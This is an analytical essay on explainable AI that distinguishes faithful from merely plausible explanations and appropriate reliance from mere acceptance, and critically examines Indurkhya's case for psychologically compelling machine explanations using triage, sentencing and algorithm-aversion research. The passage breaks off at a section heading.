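# Psychologically compelling self-explanations by AI systems: do explanations that mirror human reasoning improve acceptance?

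## Explanation, justification, faithfulness and trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the explanations it produces are technical, such as charts, scores and lists of the inputs that influenced a decision. People usually explain their own actions with reasons, beliefs, goals and norms, and some researchers propose that machines give human-style explanations, which account for decisions in the same terms. In *Is morality the last frontier for machines?* (2019), Bipin Indurkhya asked for machine explanations that are "psychologically compelling", meaning that people find them convincing, whether or not they are the logical basis of the decision.

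The debate over this proposal runs on a few everyday words, "explanation" and "trust" above all, that different writers use for different things.

### Why a learned model needs explaining

Older AI programs ran on rules that people wrote, so an engineer could print the rules a program had used to reach a conclusion. A learned model has no such rules. Training adjusts an enormous number of connection strengths, called weights, until the outputs are right often enough, and nobody decides what any one weight is for. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the reverse-engineering effort, points out that whoever runs the model can see every simulated neuron, every connection and which neurons become active for a given question. But they lack a translation of this information into ideas that a person would recognise. One obstacle, according to *Characterizing interference weights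 in a tiny language model*, is that a single neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that vary with context. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as compactly as the decoding networks that researchers had trained to replace them, so the obstacle may be smaller than people thought. This helps specialists trace a computation, but it does not yet give a patient or a loan applicant an answer.

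*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, describes two ways XAI tries to close that gap. Designers can build systems whose decisions a person could follow, or have the system explain its decisions explicitly. Miller writes that the working hypothesis behind both is that people who understand a system will be better equipped to trust it.

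### Five accounts of one decision

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is one of Indurkhya's own examples and will do for all the terms here. An emergency department runs software that orders its waiting room. A woman of 30 with a deep cut on her forearm, bandaged and no longer bleeding much, has waited half an hour. A man of 71 comes in with chest pain, and the software sends him in ahead of her. She asks why. Some machine or other might give her any of these answers:

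- A rule trace: "Rule 12: chest pain and systolic blood pressure below 100, so category 2. Rule 31: wound, bleeding under control, so category 3. Category 2 goes first."
- A list of input weights: "Blood pressure +0.41, chest pain +0.27, age +0.12, time already waited −0.03."
- A human-style reason: "I thought he might be having a heart attack, and I wanted a doctor to reach him before it did more damage."
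- A justification: "Whoever stands to lose most by waiting should go first. A heart attack can kill within the hour, and your arm will keep."
- An agreeable invention: "He was in much worse pain than you are." (The intake form behind this software records where a patient hurts. It has no box for how much.)

Miller adopts the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question that gives some of an event's causes. The rule trace and the weights are meant to do that, and so is the human-style reason, though it answers a different "why". Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, and "what for?", which asks for its purpose. Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. "I wanted a doctor to reach him" is a what-for answer, and it presupposes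 that the software was trying to bring something about. Its designers certainly were. It is debatable whether the software was, but people tend to assume so without prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a translation program that keeps making "doctor" male. A user may well think the program believes that all doctors are men, although it holds no explicit beliefs.

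*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons for it. If the software had chosen the man by tossing a coin, the whole justification would still hold. *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) draws a related distinction. A mouse explains the teeth marks in a piece of cheese, but nobody needs an argument that the marks are there, because anyone can see them. The marks are an argument that there was a mouse. Similarly, the woman already knows that the man went in first, but she may doubt that he should have, and a justification is an argument that he should.

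People can get an explanation when they want a justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) mentions the person who understands how an algorithm works but still wants to know how its results fit a legal or moral code. European data-protection guidance seems to call for this kind of justification too. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, reports that the guidance expects people to be told which categories of data went into a decision and why those categories are pertinent. Someone shown "Age +0.12" learns that age was used, but could fairly ask why it should count.

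A post hoc explanation is generated after the decision, by the same system or another one. The weights are usually post hoc, since a separate tool works them out by probing the model. They may still be accurate if the tool probed well. A rationalization is a post hoc explanation that gives plausible reasons without drawing on the process that produced the decision. The line about pain is an example. Developers can build a system that rationalizes without intending to deceive anyone. If they train a text generator on explanations that people wrote for similar decisions, it will learn what explanations sound like. Freiesleben and König criticize "explainers" that have no access to the model beyond the single prediction they are supposed to explain.

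A rationalization can be true by luck, if the generator mentions blood pressure and blood pressure did matter. Readers also can't identify a rationalization from its wording. The heart-attack sentence might come from a system that estimated the risk of a heart attack and acted on the estimate, or from a generator whose only input was that the man went first.

A self-explanation is an account of a decision given by the system that made the decision. Many current systems are language models, which often write out their working before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is not post hoc, because it comes before the answer, but researchers still have to test whether it can be read as a log, as the rule trace can.

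### Faithful and plausible

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or patience. Herman's example is a decision tree, a flow chart of questions, that runs 40 levels deep, too many for anyone to take in. Truncating it at level 10 makes it more persuasive and less descriptive. Ordinary simplification therefore counts as persuasion in this sense, so calling an explanation persuasive is not necessarily a criticism.

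Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the same contrast in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in the terms this report uses. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. It is plausible if it seems right to its audience. An explanation can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

Both hospitals receive the same two patients and both send the man in first. At Northside, his low blood pressure and chest pain actually moved him up. At Southside, the model moved him up almost entirely because he was registered at desk 3. It had learned this pattern from old records, in which ambulance crews registered their patients at that desk and those patients tended to be very ill.

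| What the woman hears | At Northside | At Southside |
|---|---|---|
| "His blood pressure was low and his chest hurt." | faithful and plausible | unfaithful and plausible |
| "He registered at desk 3." | unfaithful and implausible | faithful and implausible |

The woman reacts the same way across a row because she cannot tell which model she is dealing with. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A survey that asks patients whether an explanation "seems accurate" therefore measures plausibility.

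Jacovi and Goldberg think the top right cell may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, their other paper of that year, shows how an explanation could belong in this cell even when every recorded step is true. A program that labels film reviews as positive or negative might have one part that picks out words and another that assigns the label from those words alone. One reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "disappointed" only that it was so short. If "Iran" was associated with bad reviews in the training data, it could tip the first part towards "negative". That part could then pass on "disappointed", which yields the same label and looks like a more sensible reason. The log would correctly show that the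 label came from "disappointed", but not that "Iran" was the cause.

The same paper describes another kind of failure, in which the part that picks words could signal its verdict through the pattern of its choices, by picking many commas for one label and many full stops for the other. An account of which words it passed on would then be accurate, but the user would learn nothing from it.

Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out (the Northside sentence omits the man's age, which also counted a little), and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input than to look for a perfect one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring the degree of faithfulness an open problem, since the available tests rest on different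 assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

In this report, trust is a person's belief that a system is competent or well-meaning, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Acceptance is agreeing to a system's decision or advice, and is measured by what people choose.

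Trust in a system and reliance on it can easily differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a triage nurse who thinks little of the software may follow it all night because the department is short of staff. Another nurse may give it top marks on a trust questionnaire but overrule it whenever it contradicts what she sees.

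Acceptance needs some care too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it, under the name of reliance, as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $y^{H}$ is the person's own answer, $y^{AI}$ is the system's and $a$ is the final choice. In words: of the cases where the two disagree, how often does the person end up with the system's answer? If the nurse wanted the man first all along, her sending him first is no evidence that the software influenced her.

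Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a nurse and a piece of software disagree about which patient should come first in 100 pairs of patients. The software is right about 60 pairs and the nurse is right about the other 40. When the software gives recommendations without reasons, she accepts 36 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The hospital then attaches a warm, human-style reason to every recommendation, and she accepts 48 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rate rises from 48 to 78 per cent, and her trust score quite possibly rises too, but the number of pairs she orders correctly falls from 64 to 58.

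Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that would detect this. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches when the advice is right; for the nurse, it rises from 60 per cent to 80. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right holds firm when the advice is wrong; for her, it falls from 70 per cent to 25.

Those numbers are made up, but the same pattern appears in real data from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Richer displays of AI advice raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Because the AI was right three times out of four, people who accepted its advice more often made more correct decisions overall, even though they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Counting correct decisions can therefore make an explanation look useful when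 its only effect is to make people agree.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that highlights random but meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better by accepting the model's answer when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer.

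### Does it convince, and should it?

Experimenters can test whether an explanation convinces people by showing it to them and recording what they then believe and choose. These results can't establish whether the explanation should convince them, which depends on whether it faithfully describes how the system reached its decision and whether that decision was right.

Freiesleben and König hold that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model and should not be built to compel trust. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one aim of explanation, but only when it results from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. An obvious objection is that people do no better, since they often justify what they did without giving, or even knowing, their real reasons. Freiesleben and König accept this but reply that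 machines should meet a higher standard. They assert that standard more than they argue for it, so someone who wants a machine to be only as answerable as a decent colleague can reject it.

The Southside example shows the harm that turning it down could do. The woman hears about the man's blood pressure, finds the explanation reasonable and sits down again. The decision was right, but his blood pressure played almost no part in it, and neither she nor the nurse has any reason to look further. The next man with a failing heart may be left waiting if he walks in off the street and registers at desk 1.

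## Indurkhya's argument, premise by premise

Indurkhya makes the case for psychologically compelling explanations in a short essay that moves quickly between war, medicine, sentencing and chess. Without the examples, the argument comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will make hard moral choices, and legal barriers will not prevent it.
2. People must find those choices acceptable.
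3. People accept a formal decision procedure when other people carry it out, and resist one when a machine runs it.
4. A logical explanation does not always convince people, even if it is correct.
5. A psychologically compelling explanation would overcome their resistance.

So autonomous systems need an "explanation module" that generates psychological justifications for their decisions, and its designers should draw on research into how people reason and which arguments persuade them.

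Indurkhya doesn't quite state premise 5. He writes that machines need compelling explanations if people are to accept their decisions, which leaves open whether such explanations would be enough. But building the module makes sense only if one expects it to make some difference.

### Hard choices and acceptable ones

The essay's opening examples include a self-driving car that detects a mechanical failure and must either hit pedestrians or risk its passengers' lives in a ditch, and a companion robot that must decide whether to lie to a dying person about the chances of recovery. The premise that machines will face such choices needs qualifying, because software may influence a grave decision without making it. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) recount the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and was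 sentenced to six years. The sentence rested partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had assessed his risk.

Some critics think machines should have no role in ethics, and that designers should make it obvious that a machine is a machine. Indurkhya mostly avoids engaging with these views. He treats people and machines alike as "cognitive systems" and compares their inputs with their outputs. When others object that hackers could turn a military robot against its own side, he replies that people, too, take bribes and give in to blackmail.

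The second premise is less clear, because "acceptable" can describe a decision that people ought to accept or one that they do accept. Indurkhya first asks for decisions that people find reasonable and later for decisions that many people accept. He cites the American government's justification for dropping atomic bombs on Japan, that the bombing saved American and Japanese lives. Not everyone accepted this, and he suggests that we can learn from such cases what social groups will and won't accept. We can no doubt learn that from them, but not whether the bombing was right.

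He has a decent answer to this, at least for the cases that interest him most. He calls them Sophie's choices, after the film in which a Nazi officer makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Aneta Gadleva faced a real one in 2004, when militants who had seized a school in Beslan let some mothers leave with a breastfeeding infant. She had to leave her nine-year-old daughter behind. If neither option is better, the only standard left may be whether other people can live with the choice. That standard isn't enough for sentencing or triage, because we can find out who reoffends or dies in the waiting room, and so learn that a decision people were content with was a bad one.

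### A rule in a nurse's hands and in a machine's

Indurkhya uses triage to support the claim that people accept formal procedures from other people. Triage goes back to the Napoleonic wars, when army hospitals had far more wounded than they could treat. Staff choose the people whom immediate care will help most, and pass over those who will probably die anyway and those who can wait. Doctors later turned this into step-by-step rules that staff with less training could apply. Lee Goldman did the same for chest pain. His rule combines an electrocardiogram with three questions: whether the pain is unstable angina, whether there is fluid in the lungs, and whether systolic blood pressure is below 100. Indurkhya observes that once the medical profession has adopted a rule like this, staff don't have to agonize over refusing treatment to a badly wounded soldier who is crying for help.

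That benefits the staff, but Indurkhya offers no evidence on whether the soldier accepts the rule. The benefit also disappears when software applies the rule, since software does not worry about the soldier. The available evidence about the public is not encouraging. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites earlier research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human.

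One could defend Indurkhya by saying that patients accept triage indirectly. They trust the nurse and the nurse trusts the rule, so patients don't need to hear about the rule. Most emergency departments probably work this way. But then the rule is accepted without any explanation, compelling or otherwise, so this defense does little to support the case for an explanation module.

The examples of people rejecting machines don't show that people reject the machines' output. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson beat the best human players of the quiz game *Jeopardy* in 2011. Indurkhya notes that some scholars deny that either program understood what it was doing. Those scholars can still accept that Deep Blue's moves were good and Watson's answers right, just as people use calculators without considering them intelligent.

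Sentencing is much closer to the moral decisions Indurkhya has in mind. The machine in this example is an actuarial table, which records how often people with given characteristics have reoffended. He reports evidence that such tables are more reliable than human experts, and says that lawyers still hotly dispute their use. But a judge can read the table off a sheet of paper, just as a nurse can apply Goldman's rule from memory. So his most serious example of people resisting a machine is an example of people resisting a formula that another person applies, which they are supposed to accept.

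Indurkhya could instead distinguish the cases by saying that doctors devised triage rules and adopted them as their own, while judges would be importing the tables from statisticians and insurers. That may well be the real difference. If so, what matters is who adopted the procedure, and the remedy would be to involve the profession, with or without an explanation module.

### Aversion, appreciation and moral decisions

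Experiments support the general claim more than the examples do. However, the experiments usually compare a machine with a person using their own judgement, whereas Indurkhya's claim is about a person following a formula.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast how well real business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Human forecasters made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model on the students and 90 to 97 per cent more on the passengers. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen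 the model's. People's confidence in themselves differed much less when they had seen their own, worse forecasts (2.47 instead of 2.70), and that gap could easily be chance.

These participants did not dislike algorithms from the start, though other writers often take "algorithm aversion" to mean that. Those who had not seen the model make mistakes were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Seeing it make mistakes put people off, but they forgave a person for larger ones.

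Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and noted that earlier tests had not always found the supposed mistrust of algorithms. But in some earlier studies, people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Resistance to algorithms seems to depend a good deal on the task.

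People do seem to resist leaving moral decisions to machines. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants in the United States and Canada. In one, people read about parole decisions made either by a state committee or by a supercomputer called CompNet, and rated how permissible it was for that party to decide. The committee averaged 3.42 out of 5 and CompNet 1.80. In another, a doctor or a computer had to decide whether a child facing paralysis should have an operation that carried a 5 per cent risk of killing him. Even though the operation succeeded, people rated the decision as more permissible for the doctor (3.43) than for the computer (2.71), so fear of a bad outcome can't fully explain their resistance. These ratings concern who should decide, which is a little different from acceptance, because someone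 could object to CompNet's role and still agree that it had released the right prisoner.

People objected less when the machine only gave advice. When asked who should decide about the operation, 64 out of 100 people chose the doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. This is the closest evidence to direct support for Indurkhya's claim that people will accept from a person what they won't accept from a machine. But it is still quite indirect, because the advised doctor can overrule the computer, whereas a triage rule exists so that a busy nurse doesn't have to think it over.

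Attitudes may have shifted since 2018, when few people had ever asked a machine for moral advice, but people still lack general confidence in such advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who expected AI advisers to judge acts by the total good they do and distrusted advisers who reasoned that way.

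### Is a missing explanation the cause?

Even if people do resist machines that make moral decisions, an explanation module helps only when the resistance has to do with explanation, and several known causes don't.

Dietvorst and colleagues told their business-student forecasters little about the model except that "thoughtful analysts" had built it from past students' data. Participants were confident in it anyway until it made mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later tried a remedy that involved no explanation and found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. In *The Compensatory Nature of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead asked people to choose between a doctor and an AI device. Those who feared the device would overlook what was unique about their condition were more averse to it, although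 not every measure of this fear gave the same result.

Bigman and Gray trace part of the aversion to the belief that machines lack minds. Their participants rated CompNet's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5, against 3.70 for the committee, and also thought it less able to think and plan. To change this belief, Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe itself as capable of emotion. Ratings of its capacity to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of whether it should decide hardly changed (2.29 and 2.43). They suspect that a machine with apparent feelings also unsettles people, which would cancel the gain. The result suggests that human-sounding talk alone may not increase acceptance, but it doesn't test Indurkhya's module, because the voice described the machine's nature and gave no reasons for a decision.

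Indurkhya gets more help from research on what people think they understand. Bonezzi and colleagues asked some participants how well they understood the way a judge, recruiter or radiologist reaches a decision, and asked others the same about an algorithm doing that job. Half of each group first had to write out the process in detail. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Decision | Decider | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain it |
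|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job applicant's video interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt that they understood the human much better than the algorithm until they tried to explain how the human made the decision. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants who were told it was easy rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for the others. Ratings for an algorithm were almost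 the same in both groups (3.96 and 3.99).

This illusion could explain why people ask machines for explanations that they don't ask of each other. In the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues report that people demanded more transparency from an algorithm that assessed a car thief (5.79 out of 7) than from a judge who did so (5.17), though they wanted plenty from the judge too. They also report an experiment in which participants imagined that they had failed a screening interview and rated how much they would trust the decision. Trust averaged 4.05 for a recruiter and 2.88 for an algorithm, and the difference in felt understanding statistically accounted for a little over a third of that gap.

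In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) give the most direct evidence on whether an explanation can close the part of the gap that understanding accounts for. In five experiments with 2,699 people, they found the same illusion about doctors, and that a brief account of how a medical algorithm works made people more willing to use it. They also ran Google ads for a skin cancer app. People clicked about twice as often on the version that said the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles.

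So explaining can raise willingness to use a machine. But these explanations only described a mechanism. They didn't attribute goals, values or wants to the app, so they are weak support for a module that produces psychological justifications. Indurkhya could answer that the description worked because it was psychologically compelling, as a person would also compare a mole with pictures of bad ones. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the advertisements, because none of them described the mechanism in a way no person would recognize.

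The premise that correct explanations can fail to convince also has some experimental support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), some participants could see inside a simple model with few inputs. They were better at working out what the model would predict, but there was no sign that they followed its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

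In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A hospital might therefore get some of the benefit of Indurkhya's module by linking to an explanation, even if nobody opens it.

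Together, these findings give premise 5 a mechanism that Indurkhya did not supply. If people feel they understand a judge because they picture themselves judging, then an explanation from triage software such as "I wanted a doctor to reach him" encourages them to picture themselves making the software's decision. They should then feel that they understand the software better, and trust it somewhat more. But their sense of understanding the judge was largely an illusion, and their added trust in the software would rest on the same illusion.

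Another possible remedy is to show people that the algorithm is accurate. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people may hold algorithms to unfairly high standards of transparency even though algorithms are often more accurate than humans. Emma Young, a staff writer at the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replied that clear evidence of this accuracy would surely do more to convince a sceptical public. One of Bigman and Gray's results supports her. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer to decide about the operation, compared with 72 per cent when the computer's rate was 95 per cent. But the comparison had to be explicit. People who read about only the doctor or only the computer were no more favourable to that decider at 95 per cent than at 75.

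### Complaints that better wording leaves alone

Some people understand a machine's decision and still reject it. Indurkhya quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr, whose objections to actuarial sentencing are not about how well the tables are explained. She points out that the tables predict averages. If 60 of every 100 defendants with a certain profile reoffend, a statistician can be very sure of that rate and still have little idea whether a particular defendant will reoffend. She also objects that basing sentences on demographic and socioeconomic facts is discrimination. Finally, she notes that a judge choosing between one year and two needs to know how much the extra year will change the defendant's risk, which the tables don't show.

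A defendant who gets an extra year partly because he is poor still has the same grounds for complaint after hearing a sympathetic explanation, but if the explanation works, he is less likely to complain.

Indurkhya has two replies here. The first is that human judges also generalize from the defendants they remember, and people who assume that a judge sees the individual may be overestimating the judge, as the research on illusory understanding suggests. He could also reply that having to give reasons might improve the decisions. Nobody can write a convincing justification for "a year longer because you are poor", and a court that saw the attempt might stop counting poverty. I think the second reply is better, but it works only if the module has to name the factors that the system really used.

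He raises another difficulty himself. Until 1992, Australian courts held that the continent had been *terra nullius*, unoccupied land, when the settlers arrived, although Aboriginal people were living there. The High Court rejected this in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*. A program trained on the earlier judgments could not have made that leap, Indurkhya argues, and for the same reason a program that learns from past data cannot learn that slavery is immoral. (Today's language models condemn slavery readily, but many of the people who wrote their training text had already made the leap.)

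This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Research into what people find persuasive also reflects the past. A module built on such research in 1980 might have learned that Australian judges found *terra nullius* convincing, and repeated the doctrine to them in more polished form. A defender would have to argue that human courts did no better, and that a stated reason at least gives a later court something definite to overturn.

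Explaining how a method works also leads people to adjust their behaviour to get the result they want, as website owners do to climb Google's rankings. Indurkhya calls this the Minority Report effect, after a story by Philip K. Dick. If the software at Southside told patients that registering at desk 3 had moved a man up the list, other patients would start registering there. An invented reason about blood pressure would prevent this by hiding the real rule, which gives a hospital a bad motive for preferring the invention.

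Another question is whom the explanation should satisfy. Indurkhya cites research by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who found that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but would rather buy cars that protect their passengers. An explanation that the car saved four people on the crossing may convince those four, but probably not the passenger's widow. A module that aims to be compelling would have to either fail to convince one audience or give each a different explanation.

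Myers and Everett's finding that people distrust utilitarian advisers makes this worse, because a machine might lose trust by honestly reporting such a calculation. Indurkhya could also fairly cite the finding as support. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the researchers conclude that trust depends not just on an AI's accuracy but on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses. That is close to his view that logic alone won't persuade. A designer could act on the conclusion by building a machine that reasons in a way people are comfortable with, or one that only talks as if it does.

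### What the module would have to report

Indurkhya does not require the module to report the calculation behind a decision. He writes that even if a machine decides by calculating probabilities, it is important to explain the decision from a psychological point of view, and he wants the module to serve "any autonomous system". A module that suits any system can't depend much on how a particular one works. His comparison with dancing robots also supports this reading, because engineers program the robots to move slightly out of step purely to make them seem more human to the audience.

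Yet Indurkhya quotes the robot ethicist Alan Winfield as someone who shares his concern. Winfield challenged companies such as Google DeepMind to invent a deep learning system that can explain itself. He worried that deep learning systems are so opaque that it is practically impossible to explain how they reach their decisions. He was asking for a faithful explanation, so adding a module that produced persuasive reasons to the same opaque system would not meet his challenge.

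Indurkhya's best defence is that people are no better at giving their real reasons. He has some evidence from trolley experiments, in which participants decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants justify their choice, but Indurkhya notes that they do not necessarily act on that justification when experimenters vary the situation. His argument also allows for a module whose compelling reasons are the real ones.

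Indurkhya's essay contains no experiment, so his claim that compelling explanations would win people over was a prediction when he published it. He comes closest to evidence when he mentions MYCIN, an early medical program that lacked explanations, which developers added in a successor. It would be unfair to fault a conceptual paper for this, and the prediction is easy to test. Researchers could show people the same decision with different explanations and see whether more of them accept it. But a positive result would not show that the explanations told people how the decision was made. Loomis appealed because he could not learn how the algorithm had judged him, and a module that met every requirement in the essay could have given him convincing reasons for his six-year sentence without telling him that.

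## What makes an explanation convincing to people

The designers of Indurkhya's explanation module could draw on plenty of research. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences, most of them about people explaining things to each other. Designers can use this work to learn what listeners like, but experiments are less encouraging about whether giving listeners what they like helps them understand more.

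### What people look for

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. When the woman in the waiting room asks why the man went in first, she may mean "why him and not me?", and the answer is his chest pain. Or she may mean "why straight away and not in ten minutes?", and the answer is that a doctor had just come free. A full list of input weights doesn't answer either question, because she would still have to work out which inputs made the difference.

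People also don't expect a complete list of causes. The man went in first partly because the hospital was open and a doctor had come to work, but nobody would mention that. People pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and Miller warns that their biases influence the choice. They tend to name whatever was unusual and leave out conditions that are normally present.

A cause picked this way can fail to convince if the listener thinks of an exception. Psychologists have found that most people who are told that a lightning storm leads to a forest fire, and that there was a storm, conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do if someone also mentions that the leaves have to be dry. The woman might accept chest pain as a reason until she remembers an uncle whose chest pain was heartburn. A good explainer would anticipate this and mention the blood pressure too. Miller calls explanations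 social partly because people fit them to what they think the listener already believes.

The evidence on whether simpler explanations are more convincing is mixed. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient with two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two separate diseases could each cause one. People tended to find the single disease more satisfying, and they needed a good deal of evidence that the two diseases were more probable before they gave it up. But when the question is why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, people prefer an explanation with several causes. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they also prefer longer explanations, and ones that add a label for the thing being explained, even when the label adds no information.

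Miller concludes that people find a statistical generalization unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with it. For example, "most men with readings like his need a doctor within the hour" is less satisfying than "his heart may not be getting enough blood". This is a problem for learned models, because they learn statistical regularities.

Listeners want reasons for things that people do on purpose. Miller draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues that people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as in "the nurse slipped because the floor was wet". They usually explain an intentional act by the beliefs and desires that led the agent to choose it, as in "the nurse took the man first because she thought his heart was failing and wanted to save him". They may also explain where those reasons came from (she had trained on a cardiac ward) or what made the act possible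 (a bed was free). Malle holds that a reason has to be the agent's own, so the man's low blood pressure can't have been the nurse's reason if she didn't know about it, even if it would have been a good one.

Finally, people prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave participants a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the same study sounder, and its neuroscience more persuasive, when the result suited what they already believed. An AI system that gave everyone the same explanation would therefore convince some people and annoy others, even if it explained the decision perfectly.

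### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people will accept an explanation with nothing in it is nearly fifty years old. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people at a university photocopier in New York. Just before each person put money in, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody who wants a photocopier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the numbers who agreed:

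| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues think people follow a script of granting a favour when given a reason, and check the reason only when the favour would inconvenience them. Indurkhya's cases are much closer to the large favour in Langer's experiment, where people given an empty reason were no more likely to agree than people given none.

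However, the empty reason's success depends on just five people. Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the 33-point gain for small favours has a standard error of 14 points. Pooling small and large favours gives a gain of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance. The finding that the empty reason stops working for large favours is also uncertain, because the difference between the two gains is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

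Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, studied requests at copying machines again and found that people did seem to pay attention to the reason given. Fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies failed to reproduce the original result, although Gelman points out that Folkes did not use the same conditions and wording. In reply, Langer's group said that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim in popular business books that "because" is a magic word. Researchers have since tested empty explanations from AI systems, and those results are more useful to designers than the photocopier studies.

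### Feeling that one understands

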